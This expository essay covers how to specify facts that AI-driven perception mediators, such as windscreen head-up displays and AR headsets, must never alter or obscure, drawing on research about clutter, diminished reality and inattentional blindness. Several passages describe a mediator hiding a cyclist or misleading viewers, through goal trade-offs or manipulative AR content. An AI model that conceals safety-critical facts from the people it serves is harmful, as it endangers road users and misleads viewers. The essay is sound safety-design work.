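# Specifying which facts a perception-mediating AI must never alter or obscure

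## Perception-mediating AI and the idea of an invariant

A perception-mediating AI, or *mediator*, adds to, removes from, redraws, ranks or summarises what reaches a person's eyes and ears. Examples include a windscreen display that shows navigation arrows and an assistant that condenses forty messages into a few lines. Mediators are useful because they change what people take in, but this also means they can hide things people need to know. Engineers and regulators therefore need to specify which facts a mediator must never alter or obscure, precisely enough for a machine to check.

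A traffic scene illustrates most of the problem. A driver enters a town at 50 kilometres an hour in a car with a head-up display. The display uses a small projector in the dashboard, with mirrors and lenses, to make the car's speed, navigation directions and warnings appear to float in the driver's line of sight (Mihalascu, *How Does A Head-Up Display Actually Work?*). Suppose an AI runs this display and also labels the road with street names, a turn arrow and a pointer to a car park. Forty metres ahead, just under three seconds away at that speed, a cyclist approaches from the right on a course that will cross the car's path. The cyclist's presence, position and motion are good candidates for *protected facts*, meaning facts about the world that the AI must never alter or obscure.

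### Kinds of mediator, and what is on sale

The driver in this example sees the world directly through the windscreen, and the display adds computed light on top. Most glasses with a built-in display work the same way. *Enhancing Realism in Holographic Augmented Reality Displays through Occlusion Handling* (Han, Lee and Park, 2025) explains that this design has a physical limit. Light from the real scene always passes through the virtual image, which therefore looks translucent and loses contrast. Glare from a bright label can drown out a dim cyclist, but the label cannot block the light coming from the cyclist. Erasing a real object takes extra optics that block the incoming light. The simple version, already used in one commercial product, puts a masking panel directly in front of the eye, where it always looks blurred because the eye cannot focus on anything so close. Han and colleagues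 built a sharper version, in which a lens forms an intermediate image of the scene and an array of tiny mirrors at that image cuts out chosen regions. Their display can also cast the shadows of virtual objects onto the real scene. The inability of clear lenses to conceal things is therefore a property of today's products, and a safety case should not rely on it lasting.

Headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 cover the wearer's eyes and show video from outward-facing cameras. Software computes every pixel, so the wearer sees a cyclist only if the software draws one.

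*Diminished reality* uses that control to remove real objects from the displayed view by painting over them with plausible background. *FocusAdapt* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that removes distracting objects while a person tidies a room or assembles blocks. It takes the background from a three-dimensional model of the empty room, made beforehand from about ten minutes of video. On a road, a system would have no such recording of the tarmac behind a passing cyclist, and would have to piece the background together from earlier frames or invent it. Privacy is another reason to remove objects. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) starts from evidence that many users of shared mixed-reality spaces want object-by-object control, and looks for a way to let them choose which of their real belongings the other participants see.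 People have good reasons to want things out of view, so a rule against all removal would forbid too much.

Image enhancement brightens, sharpens or redraws a picture, while systems that rank or summarise may change what a person learns without changing the picture. Google's new glasses do some of both. *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026) says that a spoken command can take a photo and remove background distractions from it, and that the Gemini assistant summarises missed messages and reads out translations of signs. A wrong translation misinforms the wearer even though the sign looks the same.

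Most smart glasses on the market in late 2026 cannot change the wearer's view. Komando (2026) reports in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* that Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Most of Meta's models have a camera and speakers but no display. Road to VR's *Google & Samsung Reveal Smart Glasses for Fall Launch* describes the Google and Samsung glasses the same way. Hayden (2026) reports in *Android XR Glasses from Warby Parker & Gentle Monster Coming Dec. 10th* that these go on sale on 10 December 2026, starting at $395.

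Fewer glasses have a screen, and those that do can mainly add to what the wearer sees. In *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*, Sutrich (2026) still found too little to do with the glasses. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) announced a see-through pair at $2,195, due in the autumn in the United States, Britain and France, with a 51-degree field of view and lenses that darken in ten seconds. Snap writes that the glasses "aren't designed to replace the world", and by its description they add images and tint the scene without replacing anything in it.

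Headsets that could replace objects in the wearer's view have done less well, or at least Apple's has. *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes* (Velasco, 2026) relays a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that many shops sell no Vision Pros in a given month. Windscreen displays, meanwhile, are getting larger. *Mercedes-Benz wants to turn your windshield into a giant holographic display* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the company is testing glass that turns the windscreen into a private screen for films, maps and video calls. For the next few years, if a consumer product hides a cyclist, it will most likely do so by displaying something in front of them.

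### From the world to the viewer's belief

A fact has to pass several links before it can affect what the driver does, and it can drop out at any of them.

| Link | How the cyclist can drop out |
|---|---|
| World to sensor | Low sun blinds the car's camera, or a parked van stands in the way. |
| Sensor to mediator | The *recogniser*, the component that detects objects such as people or signs, misses the cyclist or classifies the bicycle as a railing. |
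| Mediator to display | The software puts a label on top of the cyclist, draws a marker half a second late, or leaves the cyclist out as irrelevant. |
| Display to attention | The turn arrow draws the driver's eyes to the left, or the cyclist is one item among thirty. |
| Attention to belief | The driver sees the cyclist, notices that the display shows no warning, and concludes that their paths will not cross. |

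On a windscreen, light from the cyclist also reaches the driver directly through the glass, so if the camera is blinded, the driver loses a label but can still see the cyclist. A camera headset has no such direct path, so any failure of the sensor or software is also a failure of the wearer's sight. Even on a windscreen, the direct path doesn't protect the last two links in the chain. A driver used to highlighted cyclists may well read an unhighlighted one as harmless.

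The parked van would hide the cyclist even from a driver with no display, so it would be odd to blame the mediator for that. Mediated perception is usually compared with the *unmediated view*, which is what the person would perceive with the mediator switched off (or, for a headset, taken off). By this standard, the mediator is at fault only for losses it causes.

### What an invariant is

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every output of the mediator, whatever else someone asks it to do. Write *w* for the state of the world at a given moment, *r* for the request that the mediator is serving, and *v* = *M*(*w*, *r*) for the view that it displays. An invariant is then a predicate *P*(*w*, *v*), a test on a pair of world and view that comes out true or false, together with the requirement that

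*P*(*w*, *M*(*w*, *r*)) is true for every *w* and every *r*.

The test has to compare the view with the actual scene. A rule about the view alone can limit the number of labels or the size of the type, but it cannot distinguish an accurate picture of an empty road from an identical picture that leaves out a cyclist, even though the omission could be fatal.

Designers more often write a goal, which the system trades off against other goals. A mediator might maximise a score such as *usefulness* − *k* × *hidden share of the cyclist*. However large the penalty *k*, enough usefulness outweighs it, and the system then covers the cyclist while working as designed. An invariant prevents this trade-off by restricting which views are permitted, and the mediator searches for the most useful view among them.

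FocusAdapt is a practical example of a trade-off. The system estimates how much attention each object will attract and how relevant it is to the task, and it removes an object when the attention estimate is above one threshold and the relevance estimate is below another. This rule is sensible for tidying a room, but if it were applied to a driver looking for the car park, it could remove a cyclist in a bright jacket, who is very eye-catching and irrelevant to parking. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that removing everything irrelevant can reduce awareness of the surroundings, and their system keeps irrelevant objects that distract little.

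In their study, 24 people worked with all the irrelevant objects present, with none present, and with only the five that had drawn most of their gaze removed. Both reductions lowered reported mental demand and completion time. The five-object condition always came in a second session, after each participant had done both tasks twice, so practice may account for part of its benefit. Even taken at face value, the finding concerns how much context to give up for focus. Someone writing an invariant would decide beforehand which objects must not be removed for the sake of focus.

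Real software can evaluate *P* only by testing the view against a model of the scene, which it builds from its sensors and recogniser. If the recogniser misses a cyclist, a label can cover that cyclist without breaking the rule "cover no detected cyclist". Any claim that a product satisfies an invariant therefore needs to include the scene model's error rate.

### Unaltered, visible, noticed

Invariants about the same fact can differ in strength, and the cyclist shows how.

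The fact is *unaltered* if the view shows it with its true value. A view breaks this condition if it erases the cyclist, or shows the cyclist ten metres further back or riding the other way. It can also break the condition by adding something misleading while leaving the original intact. Xiu (2025), in *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, gives the example of a virtual arrow that points left beside a hospital sign directing people right to the emergency room. The sign is still readable, but the view as a whole gives the wrong direction. Xiu's detector, VIM-Sense, extracts the text from the raw and augmented views, then uses a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text together) to assess whether the meaning has changed. It was right on 88.94% of 452 pairs of video clips, so it made about fifty errors.

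The fact is *visible* if the view shows it large and clear enough for a person to see. If a nearly opaque label covers all of a cyclist but one wheel, the cyclist is unaltered, in that the view shows nothing false, but is not visible. A rule might require that at least 80% of the cyclist's outline stay uncovered and that contrast stay above some minimum. Xiu also has a detector for this, ViDDAR, which uses a vision-language model to name the important objects in a scene, outlines them, computes what share of each the virtual content covers, and flags the scene when that share passes a threshold. It was 92.15% accurate on 306 pairs of images, making about 24 errors. In a trial on a Quest 3 headset, the system also made the obstructing content transparent, so it is an example of an *output policy*, a rule that modifies displayed content when that content meets a condition.

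The two detectors differ more in speed than in accuracy. ViDDAR takes 533 milliseconds on average, during which the car in the example travels about seven metres. VIM-Sense takes 7.17 seconds, so it finishes more than four seconds after the car has passed or hit the cyclist. Xiu accepts that this may be too slow for driving.

A visibility rule has to specify a baseline. An unlit cyclist on a dark road may be invisible even with the mediator off. If the rule requires only that the cyclist be "no less visible than in the unmediated view", the mediator just has to avoid making the cyclist harder to see, and a transparent display can always comply by showing nothing. If the rule sets an absolute minimum, the mediator has to make the cyclist visible, for example by adding an outline, and it will sometimes fail.

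The fact is *noticed* if a person busy with a task takes it in. The driver and the cyclist need this, but it is no longer a predicate over world and view, because the same view may serve a rested driver and fail a tired one. People also regularly fail to report plainly visible things while attending to something else, an effect psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. Eye-tracking is of limited help, since a driver can look at a cyclist without registering them. Only experiments on people can show whether drivers notice the cyclist, and these yield rates, such as the share of drivers who brake in time, whereas software tests yield a yes or no for each view. A practical approach is to find by experiment which display conditions let most drivers notice a cyclist, and then write those conditions into the visibility rule.

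### Notes on the world and parts of it

The same false content can do different amounts of harm depending on how the viewer experiences it. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) distinguishes content that annotates a person's view from content that the person takes to be part of the world. The distinction depends on *distal attribution*, in which the brain attributes a sensation to something in the surroundings. A hiker whose stick sinks into mud feels soft ground ahead, although the nerves that fired are in the hand and arm. In Rosenberg's account, early head-up displays and today's smart glasses produce annotations, while the Vision Pro and the Quest 3 can produce content that the brain treats as part of the world.

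Rosenberg lists the requirements for this, drawing on experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 1991 and 1994. Virtual objects must stay aligned with the real space and interact believably with the user and with real things. Sight, sound and touch must also stay synchronized, since a delay of as little as 70 milliseconds between them could spoil the effect. The list does not include high picture quality. Furniture in a dark room still seems real even though it is hard to see, but it would stop seeming real if a leg passed through the table.

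A floating label that reads "Road clear" is recognisably a machine's output, and a cautious driver can look past it and check. But if the system paints empty tarmac over the cyclist, the driver sees nothing to check, because the tarmac does not come across as anyone's statement. Rosenberg gives a civic example in which pedestrians see construction fences in place of homeless encampments. The experiments behind the argument concern when virtual objects feel real. It is a further inference that people then question those objects less, though it is hard to see how someone would question a fence they have no reason to think is virtual.

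If the inference is right, invariants need to be strictest for integrated content, where the viewer is least able to serve as a second check. Rosenberg proposes that advertisements placed in a scene should glow or shimmer so that nobody mistakes them for real objects. This works better for additions than for removals. To flag the missing cyclist, the mediator would have to mark a patch of apparently ordinary road, and the driver would have to know what the marking meant. Crude graphics would not reveal the removal either, if consistency matters more than picture quality, because a roughly drawn patch of tarmac could pass for road as long as it stayed in place while the car moved.

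## How clutter hides facts that are still displayed

A mediator can hide a cyclist without erasing or covering them, by adding *clutter*, meaning displayed content whose amount or arrangement makes a given item harder to find. If the cyclist appears among thirty labels, arrows and icons, the driver may not find them in time. The view still passes the tests for "unaltered" and "visible", because it shows nothing false and leaves the cyclist uncovered.

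### Crowding at the edge of vision

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, and they use peripheral vision to decide where to look next. A letter in the periphery becomes much harder to identify when other letters are close to it, an effect that Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004), in *Crowding is unlike ordinary masking*, call *crowding*. Poor peripheral acuity cannot fully explain crowding, because people easily recognise the same letter when it stands alone. Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz (2009) infer that the visual system discards information in the periphery, perhaps by pooling or averaging features across a region. A driver looking at a turn arrow on the left may therefore see only a jumble of edges on the right, where a cyclist is riding among labels, and have little reason to glance over, even though a glance would be enough to identify the cyclist.

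A rule that sets only a minimum uncovered area and a minimum contrast for the cyclist cannot detect crowding, because it ignores nearby items. It would also need to set a minimum gap between the cyclist and any label. That gap cannot be a fixed number of pixels, because labels interfere from further away when the cyclist is further from where the driver is looking. A mediator that does not track the driver's eyes would have to assume that the driver is looking at the side of the display furthest from the cyclist.

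### How search time grows

When nothing makes an item stand out, people have to search for it, which takes longer the more items there are. Psychologists summarise this with a *search slope*, the time each additional item adds. The slope is close to zero for one red label among white ones and steeper when the target resembles its neighbours.

As an illustration with invented but plausible numbers, suppose that a driver needs 500 milliseconds plus 30 milliseconds per item in view:

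*T*(*n*) = 500 + 30*n* milliseconds.

With 10 items displayed, the driver takes 0.8 seconds to find the cyclist, and with 60 it takes 2.3. If the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the cyclist is 40 metres ahead when the search begins, the cyclist is 29 metres away when the driver finds them among 10 items and 8 metres away among 60. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the driver's foot moves to the pedal, so the driver can stop in time with 10 items but not with 60.

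Suppose a regulator starts with ten protected items and adds fifty more, each for a good reason. Each added item lengthens the search for every other item by 30 milliseconds. The rule "never remove anything" therefore defeats itself, because it keeps every item on display but makes them all easier to miss.

A regulator could instead start from a deadline. If the driver must find any protected item within *D* milliseconds, this model allows at most (*D* − 500)/30 items, or 33 for a deadline of 1.5 seconds. Real cars, signs and pedestrians count towards the limit too. On a busy street they might reach it on their own, in which case the mediator should draw nothing.

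Highlighting lets people skip the search, but only for a few items at a time. If sixty items are highlighted, they no longer stand out from one another. Cueing experiments also show that highlighting some items can make people miss the ones that aren't highlighted.

### Measuring clutter in an image

The formula needs a number of items, but a street scene has no definite number. A bicycle might count as one item, or its wheels, frame and rider might count separately. Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano (2007), in *Measuring visual clutter*, tested substitutes for this count that software can calculate from the image without recognising objects.

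*Feature congestion* is based on the idea that the more cluttered a scene is, the harder it would be to add a new item that reliably draws attention. *DesignEye* (Dorai, 2008) explains that the underlying model assumes people notice what is unusual. An item stands out if its colour, brightness or orientation is far from the local average, relative to how much the surroundings vary. For a single feature, this distance is |*x* − *μ*|/*σ*, where *x* is the item's value, *μ* the local average and *σ* the local standard deviation. Suppose the labels in one area have an average brightness of 50 on a scale of 100. If their standard deviation is 5, a new label at 70 is four standard deviations from the average and is conspicuous. If their standard deviation is 20, the same label is only one standard deviation away and blends in.

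To score an image, the software measures local variation in colour, contrast and orientation at several scales and keeps the highest value for each feature. It then combines the three in a weighted sum and averages the result over the image. The map produced before averaging shows where the congestion is.

*Subband entropy* measures clutter as the amount of visual information in an image. Software splits the image into layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and computes the Shannon entropy of each layer, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the layer's values that fall in the *i*-th range. Unpredictable layers score higher than plain or repetitive ones. Henderson, Chanceaux and Smith (2009), in *The influence of clutter on real-world scene search*, liken the measure to JPEG compression, which cannot encode a cluttered image compactly without visible loss.

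Rosenholtz and colleagues compared both with *edge density*, a simple measure of how many edges an image contains. In their experiments, people searched maps for small arrows or striped patches, and all three measures predicted search times fairly well. Another experiment suggested that colour variation adds to clutter, and only feature congestion takes that variation into account.

Photographs are less predictable. Henderson and colleagues asked 16 students to find a tiny grey T or L at a random position in each of 60 photographs, giving them about six seconds per photograph. They then tested how much of the variation between photographs each measure explained.

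| Measure | What it calculates | Share of variation in search time explained | Share of variation in missed targets explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature congestion | Local variation in colour, contrast and orientation | 27% | 16% |
| Subband entropy | Unpredictability of the image's layers | 18% | 28% |
| Edge density | Quantity of edges | 28% | 29% |

The simplest measure did at least as well as the other two, and all three left more than 70% of the variation unexplained. *Active visual search in naturalistic environments reflects individual differences*, a 2023 study of people searching immersive real-world scenes, found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.595 between clutter and search time.

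Part of the unexplained variation probably comes from factors that can't be measured from the image alone. Henderson and colleagues suspect that it matters whether the viewer is familiar with the scene and whether its objects belong together. The viewer's task also matters. Labels for parking spaces are clutter to a driver watching for cyclists and useful to one looking for somewhere to stop, yet the image gets the same score in both cases. Knowledge matters too, because a car's owner knows where its speed readout is, while someone who has just hired the car has to search for it.

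Moacdieh and Sarter (2017), in *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance*, separate the quantity of data on a display from its organisation, and study how both interact with stress. Designers may therefore be able to make an item easier to find by grouping or realigning the content, without removing any of it. In the experiment, eye movements helped to explain slow and mistaken searches. They suggest that such measurements could trigger changes to a display in real time, in response to the difficulty a viewer is actually having.

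A clutter limit should also be based on the share of searches that take too long, rather than on the average search time. In *Development of a quantitative measurement on visual clutter in see through display*, a 2023 study of a fighter cockpit display, people searched for targets at four levels of clutter. The experimenters treated any search over ten seconds as too late for real flight. The share of late searches rose from 1% at the lowest level to 4%, 7% and finally 20%. Between the first two levels, the mean search time fell slightly, from 2.83 to 2.61 seconds, while the number of late searches rose from two to eight. Those counts are small, but they illustrate how an average can improve while dangerous delays become more common. The study recommends a ceiling of 3.87% of the display's pixels, but the experiment should be repeated in a car before that figure is used there.

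### Head-up position and added symbols

Projecting information onto a windscreen helps drivers because they no longer have to look down to read it. In *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, Wickens and Ververs (1998) measured this benefit separately from the drawbacks of the symbols themselves. In a flight simulator, 24 licensed pilots followed commands to change heading, altitude and airspeed, and squeezed a trigger whenever they spotted a distant helicopter. The instruments appeared either over the outside scene or on a monitor below it, about 65 centimetres from the pilot. The experimenters matched the contrast in the two positions, unlike in an earlier experiment, where the head-up symbols were much fainter.

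They also varied how much the display showed. One version had only the instruments the task required, another added irrelevant readings such as wind, engine speed and the time, and a third included the same additions but dimmed them.

Pilots responded 710 milliseconds faster to commands and 660 milliseconds faster to helicopters when the instruments were head-up. The irrelevant readings slowed both responses, but by less than the head-up position sped them up. They slowed both even when the instruments were on the lower monitor, where the readings could not overlap a helicopter, so overlap cannot explain the whole slowdown. Pilots may have spent longer reading the panel.

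Dimming the additions helped pilots spot helicopters outside. They did so about as quickly as with no additions, although a small delay could have gone undetected in a group of 24. The dimmed additions still slowed their responses to commands on the display itself. Dimming may therefore be a good compromise for content that someone might want but does not need at the moment.

The helicopters appeared four times in each of ten blocks, so the pilots were expecting them. Wickens and Ververs cite earlier work in which a head-up display slowed pilots' reactions to an airliner that unexpectedly taxied onto their runway. A cyclist coming out of a side street is more like the airliner, because the driver isn't expecting one.

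### Removing content to protect a fact

Aircraft displays already remove information for safety. *AC 25-11B* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner displays, recommends that designers consider a way to reduce clutter. For example, when an aircraft is in an *unusual attitude*, pitched or banked far beyond its normal range, the display may automatically remove whatever the pilot does not need to recover quickly.

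According to *Unusual Attitudes*, from the avionics maker Garmin, the display removes some content when the nose is more than 30 degrees up or 20 degrees down, or when the bank exceeds 65 degrees. It keeps altitude, airspeed, attitude and vertical speed. At still steeper pitch angles, red chevrons point towards the horizon. *Flight Instruments*, from the manual for Garmin's G1000 system, lists what disappears, including the inset map, wind data, outside temperature, clock and traffic annunciations.

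The display removes warnings about other aircraft, which most people would list as protected facts, because knowing which way is up matters more for those few seconds. A list of protected facts therefore has to depend on the situation. If *K*(*s*) is the set of facts the viewer needs in situation *s*, the invariant can require every fact in *K*(*s*) to stay visible, while the mediator removes other content to keep the view within its clutter limit. Ship charts combine a small core that no one may remove with layers the navigator can switch off.

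The FAA guidance also includes a test for what designers may hide. They should make sure that the crew can always recover hidden information by the time they need it. Information shown only part of the time should reappear automatically when its value becomes abnormal, and the crew should be able to call it up themselves. Several items that pop up together should not create new clutter.

The facts that most need constant visibility are those that can become urgent faster than a person can retrieve them. By this test, a car could hide its fuel level on a motorway and show it again when the tank runs low, because the driver then has many minutes to respond. It should always show a cyclist three seconds away, because by the time the driver thought to ask, it would be too late.

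The aircraft rule is easy to automate because the aircraft measures pitch and bank directly. A car that cleared its windscreen of labels whenever a cyclist was on a collision course would have to recognise the cyclist first, and if it failed, all the labels would stay up. Speed and brake pressure are safer triggers because they don't depend on recognition. A car could strip its display to the essentials in every town, or whenever the driver brakes hard.

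## How highlighting one thing makes people miss another

A driver looking at a turn arrow on the windscreen may miss a cyclist, even if the arrow is the only thing displayed. *Attention capture* occurs when one item draws attention away from others. A flashing label does this through its appearance, while a frame around a pedestrian does it by indicating that the pedestrian is important to watch. If attention then stays on the display, or on whatever the display marks, researchers call this *attentional tunnelling*. Both capture and tunnelling can lead to inattentional blindness.

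### Missing things in plain view

Simons and Chabris (1999) gave the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness. They asked people to watch a video of two teams passing balls and count the white team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked in, faced the camera, thumped their chest and left after nine seconds. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review that Simons co-wrote, reports that about half the viewers did not notice. In another version, Simons and Chabris superimposed separate films of the two teams so that the players looked transparent, much as a head-up display lays one transparent scene over another. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) notes that viewers missed the unexpected visitor more often in this version.

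Hults and colleagues insist that the missed item must be truly unexpected. People who know that something might appear reserve some attention for it, so the experiment then measures how well they divide their attention. Each participant can therefore supply only one critical trial, because people who have seen an unexpected item such as a gorilla, or been asked about one, start looking for more.

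Expertise does not prevent the effect. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last set. Twenty of the 24 missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training in a second experiment. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, which probably contributed, because Hults and colleagues report that people more often notice an unexpected object when it resembles what they are looking for.

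Radiologists also miss things that matter to the patient, though less often. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes.

Nobody had highlighted anything in these scans, so the search task was enough to cause the misses. A mediator that gets a driver to look for a car park could likewise cause the driver to miss a cyclist, even with no bright label on the windscreen.

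### Correct cues

A correct cue can still make people miss something else. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search the terrain for camouflaged targets, some of which the display cued. The cues helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were right only 75% of the time instead of always. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, likewise found that people more often detected an unexpected target shown alongside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

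A likely explanation is that people who trust a cue stop searching once they have found what it marks. If so, a car with a better recogniser will miss fewer cyclists, but drivers will trust it more and become less likely to spot the ones it does miss. Tests with an unreliable prototype, or with drivers who have not yet learned to trust the system, would understate this effect.

In *Inattentional Blindness in Augmented Reality Head-Up Display-Assisted Driving*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) showed driving videos to three groups, 60 people in all, with a different kind of overlay for each group, and recorded their responses to pedestrians crossing the road. The overlay reduced misses when it highlighted the pedestrians and increased them when it did not. In a second experiment, 20 people watched videos in which the overlay never highlighted pedestrians, and they missed more pedestrians when their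 workload was high.

Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube, to a target inside a model cadaver. Seventeen saw only the camera picture, and 15 also saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The experimenters had left a screw in the cadaver and draped an optic nerve into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it. The outlines made navigation more accurate, but 14 of the 15 people who saw them noticed neither the screw nor the displaced nerve, compared with 5 of the 17 who saw only the camera picture.

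Hults and colleagues compare this study with three others. The table gives the number of people who missed the unexpected item in each.

| Study | Unexpected item | Without an overlay | With an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, first study | Screw and displaced nerve (missed both) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Dixon and colleagues, second study | Screw | 10 of 25 (40%), with guidance on a second monitor | 17 of 25 (68%) |
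| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 1 of 10 (10%), with no guidance | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab at the edge of the picture | 17 of 24 (71%) | 37 of 49 (76%) |

Hults and colleagues object that anyone who spotted one of Dixon's two problems might have started looking for another. Counting the people who missed both avoids this objection, because nothing had alerted them. The gap of 64 percentage points is also too large to plausibly be due to chance, even among 32 people.

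Moving the guidance off the picture may not solve the problem. In the second study by Dixon and colleagues, both groups had the same information, and fewer people missed the screw when the guidance was on its own monitor. But in the study by Marcus and colleagues, 6 of the 10 people who used guidance on a separate screen missed the clip, about the same proportion as with the overlays. This may be because following guidance takes up attention wherever the guidance appears.

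Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no substantial increase in misses with an overlay. Their 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation without handling any equipment, which the experimenters suggest left them with more attention to spare. Workload made a much larger difference than the overlay. Of the people who had to count instrument movements, 36 of 39 missed a swab, compared with 18 of the 34 who only watched. About 90% of participants noticed a second foreign object, a suture in the centre of the picture, with or without an overlay. However, the study is too small to rule out a serious increase in misses. By a standard calculation, its figures for the swab are compatible with anything from 17 percentage points fewer misses with an overlay to 26 more.

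### Wrong cues

A wrong cue does harm more directly, by sending people to the wrong place. *Enhancing visual search performance*, a dissertation, describes three experiments on a desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality scene. People searched for a routine target, which the display sometimes cued, and for a less expected target of higher priority, which it never cued. Cues sped up the search overall, but people tended to follow them even when they were wrong. The experiments found only a trend towards missing the high-priority target.

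A frame drawn around an empty patch of road misstates where the pedestrian is. This breaks the invariant that the view must show the fact unaltered, and software can in principle detect the mismatch. A frame drawn correctly around a pedestrian on the left passes that test. It also passes any test of whether the cyclist on the right is uncovered, even if the frame stops the driver from looking to the right.

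### Extra content that points at nothing

Much of what a mediator displays, such as speed, messages and the time, does not point to anything in the scene. Evidence that such content can make people miss a hazard goes back to a NASA study, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980). Eight airline pilots flew landing approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, 18 with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. They followed the flight path more accurately with the head-up display. But when another aircraft unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display, compared with 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the aircraft when using the head-up display.

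The two sets of instruments differed in format as well as position, so position alone may not explain the delay. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe a later simulator study by Wickens and Long that used identical symbols in both positions. Pilots were still slower to respond to an unexpected aircraft on the runway when the symbols were head-up. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard also cite work by Wickens and colleagues suggesting that head-up displays cause this kind of blindness only when an event is truly unexpected.

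De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard tested a windscreen head-up display on a closed 3.5-kilometre road. Twenty-four people followed another car at about 56 kilometres an hour while reading aloud text messages of one, two or three lines from the display. They also had to call out whenever they saw the other car's central brake light come on, or a child-sized mannequin or small grey square at the roadside. Each driver met six of these events at each message length and six with no message, for a total of 144 events per condition.

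| Text on the windscreen | Events missed | Events noticed late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 144 (2.8%) | 1 |
| One line | 9 of 144 (6.3%) | 5 |
| Two lines | 14 of 144 (9.7%) | 5 |
| Three lines | 15 of 144 (10.4%) | 7 |

The experiment clearly shows that reading messages increased misses and late responses, but the differences between message lengths could be chance. When drivers did notice something, the average distance at which they noticed it fell from 46 metres with no text to 35 metres with three lines, a loss of about 0.7 seconds at that speed. This comparison leaves out many events for which the distance could not be worked out.

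Eye-tracking showed that the drivers had looked directly at the item in 33 of the 42 missed events. In 29 of those 33, the item was the brake light straight ahead of them. None of the drivers missed the child. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard had predicted this, because earlier research suggests that important objects draw attention more easily than unimportant ones. That is encouraging for pedestrians and cyclists, but the drivers had done a practice lap and knew that mannequins would appear. By Hults and colleagues' strict definition, the experiment measured divided attention, and drivers might be more likely to miss a truly unexpected child. Reading aloud is also more demanding than ignoring a clock in the corner of the windscreen, so the figures do not apply to every kind of added content.

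*On the Go with AR* (Kim, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 people wearing a Microsoft HoloLens 2, a see-through headset. Each person walked along an indoor corridor eight times, searching for six real and six virtual glowing "gems". On half the walks, virtual decoration covered about two-thirds of the walls. On half, the walkers had to stay inside a virtual green ring that moved at 0.92 metres a second. A virtual Godzilla 1.9 metres tall stood in a side passage on every walk.

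Eight of the 24 people never noticed Godzilla. Only one person first noticed it while following the ring, and more people first noticed it when the decoration was sparse than when it was dense. But neither the ring nor the decoration measurably reduced the number of gems people found, so a developer who tested only task performance would have found no problem.

The headset's fairly narrow field of view may explain part of the ring's effect. The headset can draw virtual objects only within that field, and people turned their heads less while following the ring, so Godzilla may sometimes never have appeared in front of them. A real hazard could be visible outside that field, though people who look around less are also less likely to see one.

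Other experiments have found benefits. The University of Glasgow's *New research probes effectiveness of AR to improve self-driving car safety* describes a study of people who do other tasks while supervising a self-driving car. As Autonomous Vehicle International reports, participants tracked moving objects or copied phone numbers during 40 simulated driving scenarios, either on a tablet or on an overlay across their view of the road. They were more aware of the road with the overlay, especially when visual cues drew their attention to developing situations. The overlay is therefore better than a tablet for people who are going to do a second task while supervising the car. To show that the overlay is harmless compared with an unmediated view, the experiment would need a group with no overlay and no tablet.

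### What people mean when they report seeing nothing

Many of these miss rates are based on what people say afterwards about what they noticed. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* that these reports overstate how blind people were. People who answered "no" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual still did better than chance when they had to choose between possible answers about the unexpected item, such as its colour or location. Trials with no unexpected item also showed that people are generally biased towards saying they noticed nothing.

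Signal detection theory, the standard way to separate sensitivity from bias, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half the people who pass a cyclist report seeing one, and that 5% of people who pass no cyclist also report one. Their sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(0.50) − *z*(0.05) ≈ 1.64,

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. People with the same sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would report the cyclist 79% of the time when there was one and 21% of the time when there was not. The miss rate would fall from 50% to 21% without any change in what people saw.

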